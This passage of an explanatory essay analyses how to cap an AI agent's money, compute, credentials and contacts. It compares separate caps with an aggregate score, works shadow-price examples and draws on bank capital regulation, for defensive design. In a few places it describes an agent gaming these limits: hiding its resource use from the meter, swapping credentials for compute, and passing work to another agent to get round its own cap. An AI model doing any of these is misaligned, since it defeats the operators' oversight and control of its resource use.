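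To avoid overspending within a single call, the library reserves the estimated cost beforehand and refuses the call if too little money remains. The default estimate is four to six times the real cost, so the library can refuse a call that the agent could have afforded. It still can't guarantee that spending stays under the cap for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers bill for this hidden reasoning and the usual limit on output doesn't cover it.

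An aggregate limit would be just as vulnerable to this delegation error, since it also depends on one correct running total. Under both designs, access is harder to divide than money, because two helpers can use the same password without using it up, whereas a dollar can be spent only once. Dividing a credentials cap among helpers works only if the software also tracks who has a copy of each credential.

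### No direct test on an agent's power

None of these studies compares a power score with separate caps on money, compute, access and contacts. Shah and Jeewa come closest to testing the scalar penalty, because they compare weighted sums with a method that keeps the objectives separate. *Why Dedicated Critics* compares pooled with separate estimates, but both versions use separate limits. Lamb, Lin, Ye and Tan, Khan and their colleagues study how well agents estimate, respect or share budgets. The constrained RLHF work is the closest to a direct comparison, but it measured text quality.

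A direct test looks feasible. Lamb's agents already work in a simulated world of apps, to which researchers could add a bank balance, rented processors, passwords and people to write to. They could train the same agent once under four separate caps and once under an aggregate limit just high enough to allow the same plan, and then give it easy ways to replace one resource with another. To compare the designs, they would need to record the largest amount of each resource the agent gained, including resources that neither design measured.

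## Can separate caps and an aggregate limit be combined?

A designer doesn't have to choose between separate caps and an aggregate limit. An agent can face both at once:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i w_i\, x_i(\pi) \le L$$

The caps stop the agent from taking too much of any one resource, and the aggregate limit stops it from taking a lot of all of them. Suppose there are four resources, and the aggregate score adds up the agent's use of each as a fraction of its cap. Both constraints then matter only if the limit is between 1 and 4, because an agent at all four caps scores exactly 4, and a limit of 1 or less already keeps each resource within its cap.

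Even a limit near the top of that range is useful. With a limit of 3.2, an agent can reach three of its caps and still use a fifth of its allowance for the fourth resource. The limit forbids only plans whose unused fractions add up to less than 0.8. These make up just $0.8^4/24 = 1.7\%$ of the combinations that the caps allow, but they are the ones in which the agent has nearly the maximum of everything. If harm is the product of the four fractions, forbidding them lowers the worst case from 1 to $0.8^4 = 0.41$.

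### The two jobs under both limits

The capped plan of 8 analysis and 8 outreach jobs scores 3.6, so a limit of 3.2 forces the agent to give something up. At the new optimum, the compute cap and the aggregate limit both bind:

$$4u + v = 40, \qquad 0.183\,u + 0.267\,v = 3.2$$

The solution is 8.45 analysis jobs and 6.19 outreach jobs.

| | Caps only | Limit of 3.2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis jobs | 8 | 17.5 | 8.45 |
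| Outreach jobs | 8 | 0 | 6.19 |
| Money | $240 | $175 | $208 |
| Compute (GPU-hours) | 40 | 69.8 | 40 |
| Access (credentials) | 16 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Contacts | 24 | 0 | 18.6 |
| Task value | 104 | 139.6 | 98.6 |

Adding the limit to the caps lowers the task value by 5.4 points, or 5.2%. The agent cuts outreach, which adds less task value per point of score, and uses the freed GPU-hours for a little more analysis. It now contacts fewer than 19 people, so the cap of 24 contacts does not constrain it.

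To find the prices, let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the compute cap and $\mu$ the multiplier on the aggregate limit. Both jobs must break even:

$$4\lambda + 0.183\,\mu = 8, \qquad \lambda + 0.267\,\mu = 5$$

This gives $\lambda = 1.38$ per GPU-hour and $\mu = 13.6$ per point of score. The total penalty per unit of a resource is its own multiplier plus its weight times $\mu$.

| Resource | Own multiplier | Share from the aggregate limit | Full price | Price under caps only |
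|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GPU-hour | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.72 | 2 |
| Credential | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Contact | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |

The agent is now penalized for using money and access even below their caps, so a 60-dollar subscription has to add at least 2.7 points to the task score to be worth buying. The drawback is that the agent gains by hiding its use of any of the four resources from the meter.

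Adding the aggregate limit doesn't stop every substitution. In the earlier example of a database where each extra credential saves a GPU-hour, an agent under caps alone took all 20 credentials and gained 6.4 points. With an added limit of 3.2, a credential counts 0.68 against the agent and a GPU-hour is worth 1.72, so the agent still takes all 20. It stays within the limit by cutting outreach to 4.5 jobs, and it gains 5.5 points. If 20 credentials is too many, the designer has to lower the credentials cap.

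### Two scores for one bank

Banks have worked under overlapping limits for decades. A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with equity, which belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum amount of equity $E$ for the assets $A_i$ that the bank holds:

$$E \ge k \sum_i w_i A_i$$

For a bank with a given amount of equity, a capital requirement sets an aggregate limit on a weighted sum of assets. A risk-based requirement gives riskier assets higher weights, while a leverage ratio gives every asset a weight of 1.

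*Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) reports that each kind of capital score has encouraged banks to game it. American regulators introduced a formal leverage ratio in 1981 and soon worried that banks were replacing safe assets with risky ones, which required no more equity. The international Basel accord of 1988 therefore added risk weights in five broad categories. A loan to a very safe company had the same weight as a loan to a shaky one, so banks had a reason to prefer riskier loans within each category. A 2004 revision let large banks calculate weights with their own models, and a study of German banks found evidence that they gamed those too. Some regulators gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero. Many banks that failed or nearly failed in 2008 and 2009 had looked healthy by the risk-based measure, and several studies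 found that simple leverage ratios predicted trouble better than that measure did.

After the crisis, regulators tightened the leverage ratio for the largest banks and kept the risk-based requirement. Suppose a bank has 12 billion dollars of equity and must meet a risk-based requirement of 12% and a leverage ratio of 5%, the full rates for JPMorgan Chase at the time. The risk-based rule allows up to 100 billion dollars of consumer loans, which have a weight of 1, and any amount of US government bonds, which have a weight of 0. The leverage ratio allows up to 240 billion dollars of assets of any kind. Under both rules, the bank can hold at most 100 billion in loans and 240 billion in total, so its holdings are limited even if an asset is mistakenly given a weight of zero.

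### How competing requirements distort what banks do

Greenwood and colleagues argue for a single risk-based requirement. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome if regulators know the true risk weights and banks can't game them. Adding a second requirement with different weights makes the outcome worse, because different requirements then bind for different banks.

Their example compares Wells Fargo, which is good at consumer lending, with Goldman Sachs, which needs a large stock of government bonds for its trading business. If the risk-based rule binds for Wells Fargo, it can hold more government bonds without more equity. If the leverage ratio binds for Goldman Sachs, it needs no more equity for a consumer loan than for a government bond. Each bank then has a reason to move into the other's business, even if the other bank is better at it.

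They found signs of this at 13 large banks. By their estimate, another dollar of credit-card lending required 10.5 cents of equity at Wells Fargo but only 2.8 cents at Goldman Sachs. That could raise Wells Fargo's funding cost by up to 0.15 percentage points, in an industry that earns about 1% on its assets. The banks also became more alike between 2012 and 2016. If one bank's ratio of risk-weighted to total assets started 10 percentage points above another's, the gap shrank by 2.5 points on average. This convergence was much weaker in earlier periods. But the sample is small, the estimates are rough, and they say they don't know how much harm the convergence did.

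Their objection applies only to multiple limits on the same thing. They see no problem with one tax on carbon and another on sulphur, or with a separate rule on how much cash a bank can raise quickly. Whether the objection applies to an AI agent therefore depends on whether power is one danger or several. Their argument supports a single score if money, compute, access and contacts all contribute to one danger and the designer knows the right weights. It allows separate caps for actions that do different kinds of harm, as stealing a password and sending a mass email might.

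A company that runs several agents could see a similar distortion. Under the combined limits, the agent in the example values a GPU-hour at 1.72 points. An agent that does only outreach reaches its contacts cap after 8 jobs and has 32 GPU-hours left. If the first agent can pass analysis to the outreach agent, it can avoid its own compute cap. This would also happen under separate caps alone. To prevent it, the company needs a shared compute cap for both agents.

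Two comments published with Greenwood and colleagues' paper defend overlapping rules. The economist Andrew Metrick questions whether a single rule is still best when the weights are uncertain. He compares the problem to crossing a street. Most parents tell their children to look both ways even when drivers have a red light, because a driver might not stop, the delay is small, and a mistake could be fatal. Greenwood and colleagues would average the weights from all plausible models, but Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, doubts that regulators can list them all. He worries most about assets that seem safe until a crisis. He adds that a simple ratio lets Congress and the public check whether regulators have become too lax.

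The two sides are closer than this suggests. Greenwood and colleagues recommend weakening the leverage ratio instead of abolishing it, so that it has little effect in normal times but shows regulators when banks load up on assets with low risk weights. Tarullo also wants to change it so that it constrains banks less often.

### The leverage ratio as a backstop

American rules have since moved in this direction. The Federal Reserve's *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025), a staff memo, reports that the leverage ratio had in many cases become a binding constraint, which discouraged banks from low-risk business such as trading government bonds. The new rule, which took effect in April 2026, replaces a fixed 2% buffer with one that depends on how much damage the bank's failure could do to the financial system. The text published by the OCC, another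 bank regulator, describes the ratio's intended role as a "backstop" to the risk-based requirement.

The staff estimated that the change would lower required equity by 13 billion dollars, or less than 2%, across the largest banking groups. Requirements for their subsidiary banks would fall by 219 billion dollars, but the groups would have to keep nearly all of that equity. The memo concedes that banks could use the change to borrow more against risks that the risk weights miss. Critics said that it would weaken the system without helping the bond market. The estimates are forecasts by the agencies that wrote the rule, so they don't show whether it worked.

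Regulators have also proposed removing an overlap within the risk-based rules. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* explains that the largest banks calculate their risk-based ratio in two ways and must use the lower result. Orrick (2026) summarises a March 2026 proposal to replace the two calculations with one that doesn't rely on banks' own models. The leverage ratio would remain as a separate check.

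For an agent, the equivalent of a backstop is an aggregate limit that ordinary tasks don't reach. In the example, a limit of 3.6 instead of 3.2 would not restrict the agent's ordinary work. If the agent then discovered the database, its score could rise to 3.83 under the caps alone. The limit would hold it at 3.6, and an alert at that point would let the operator know that something had changed.

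The comparison with banks is imperfect because both bank rules are weighted sums, so neither caps a single asset the way a compute cap limits a single resource for an agent. The history is good evidence that a second limit can cover mistakes in the first and that it causes distortions if it always binds, but it isn't a test of combining caps with a score.

### Setting the limits and enforcing them

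It makes sense to set the caps first. A designer can start with the largest amount of each resource that ordinary tasks have needed, add a small margin, and lower the cap if a smaller amount is already dangerous. Dividing each resource by its cap gives a reasonable first set of weights. The designer can then raise the weight of any resource that makes the others more dangerous. The aggregate limit should be slightly above the highest score that legitimate tasks reach, which is usually well below 4 because few tasks need the maximum of every resource.

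A list of permitted tools, as in Ye and Tan's contracts, is one way to cap everything else at zero. An agent hired to analyse data then can't make payments, even if it has technical access to the payment system.

Because agents often exceed budgets they can see, software outside the agent should enforce any limit that matters for safety. In Ye and Tan's assessment of eight toolkits for building agents, all could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none offered a cost budget or a rule for dividing budgets among helpers.

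Separate caps are easier to enforce than an aggregate limit because each service can enforce its own. A payment provider can block spending above $300, and a mail server can refuse a 25th recipient, without needing the other's records. An aggregate limit needs one program that receives readings for all four resources and can block all of them. If that program fails, separately enforced caps still hold. Pooling is simpler only where resources share a unit, as with Ethereum's proposed single maximum fee.

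Different limits can trigger different responses. A designer could end the run when the agent reaches its credentials cap, but respond to a high total score by pausing new purchases and asking a person to review the task.

### Using shadow prices to find misplaced caps

Shadow prices can show the designer which caps to reconsider. If the designer trains the agent with learned multipliers, the multipliers are rough estimates of the shadow prices. If outside software enforces the caps, the designer can estimate a cap's shadow price by raising that cap in a simulator and measuring how much more the agent achieves. In the combined example, raising the compute cap from 40 to 44 GPU-hours adds 5.5 points, or about 1.38 points per GPU-hour, which matches the multiplier.

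A multiplier of zero suggests that a cap is too loose. The multiplier on the contacts cap is zero here, so the designer could lower the cap from 24 to 19 without hurting performance on this task, though busy days or other tasks may need the higher cap.

A high multiplier means that raising a cap slightly would add many points, but keeping the cap low may be justified if the resource is dangerous. To compare caps, the designer can calculate how many points 1% of each is worth. Under the original four caps, 1% of the compute cap is 0.4 GPU-hours, worth 0.8 points, and 1% of the contacts cap is 0.24 people, worth 0.24 points. If the designer considers these amounts equally dangerous, the compute cap is too tight relative to the contacts cap. Raising the compute cap by 1% and lowering the contacts cap by 1% would add 0.56 points without increasing the danger.

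Changes in the multipliers are informative too. If they all double at once, someone has probably changed the scale of the reward. If only the multiplier for credentials jumps, the agent may have a new kind of task or a new use for passwords.

### Do more limits mean more mistakes?

The combined design has four caps, four weights and an aggregate limit. Eight of these nine numbers are independent, compared with four in either design alone, so the designer has twice as many chances to make a mistake.

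But mistakes that loosen a limit do less damage, because a plan must satisfy every limit at once. The table shows how much compute the agent uses after three such mistakes, with an aggregate limit of 3.2.

| Mistake | Caps only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 69.8 | 40 |
| Weight on credentials is half what it should be | 40 | 80.8 | 40 |
| Compute cap is 80 instead of 40 | 80 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
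| Compute meter reads half | 80 | 96 | 80 |

With the wrong weight on credentials, the capped plan scores exactly 3.2, so the agent goes back to 8 jobs of each kind. With the wrong compute cap, the aggregate limit keeps compute below 70 GPU-hours. The faulty meter does more damage because it affects both limits.

A designer can reduce the nine numbers to five by always setting each weight to 1 divided by the cap, but then a mistake in a cap also changes its weight. If the compute cap is mistakenly set to 80 GPU-hours instead of 40, the weight on compute is halved, and the aggregate limit no longer stops the agent from using all 80. The aggregate limit gives more protection if its weights come from a separate judgement of danger.

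The weights are also harder to choose than the caps. Different experts can set the caps one at a time, but a designer has to choose the weights jointly, as *Position* notes for penalty coefficients. Rough weights are less risky, though, when caps are in place.

The main drawback of adding limits is that a single limit set too tight can hold back the whole task. If the designer sets the aggregate limit at 1.6 instead of 3.2, the agent drops outreach and the task value falls to 69.8, about a third less than under the caps alone. The operator will probably notice the lost work and can use the shadow prices to find which limit caused it.
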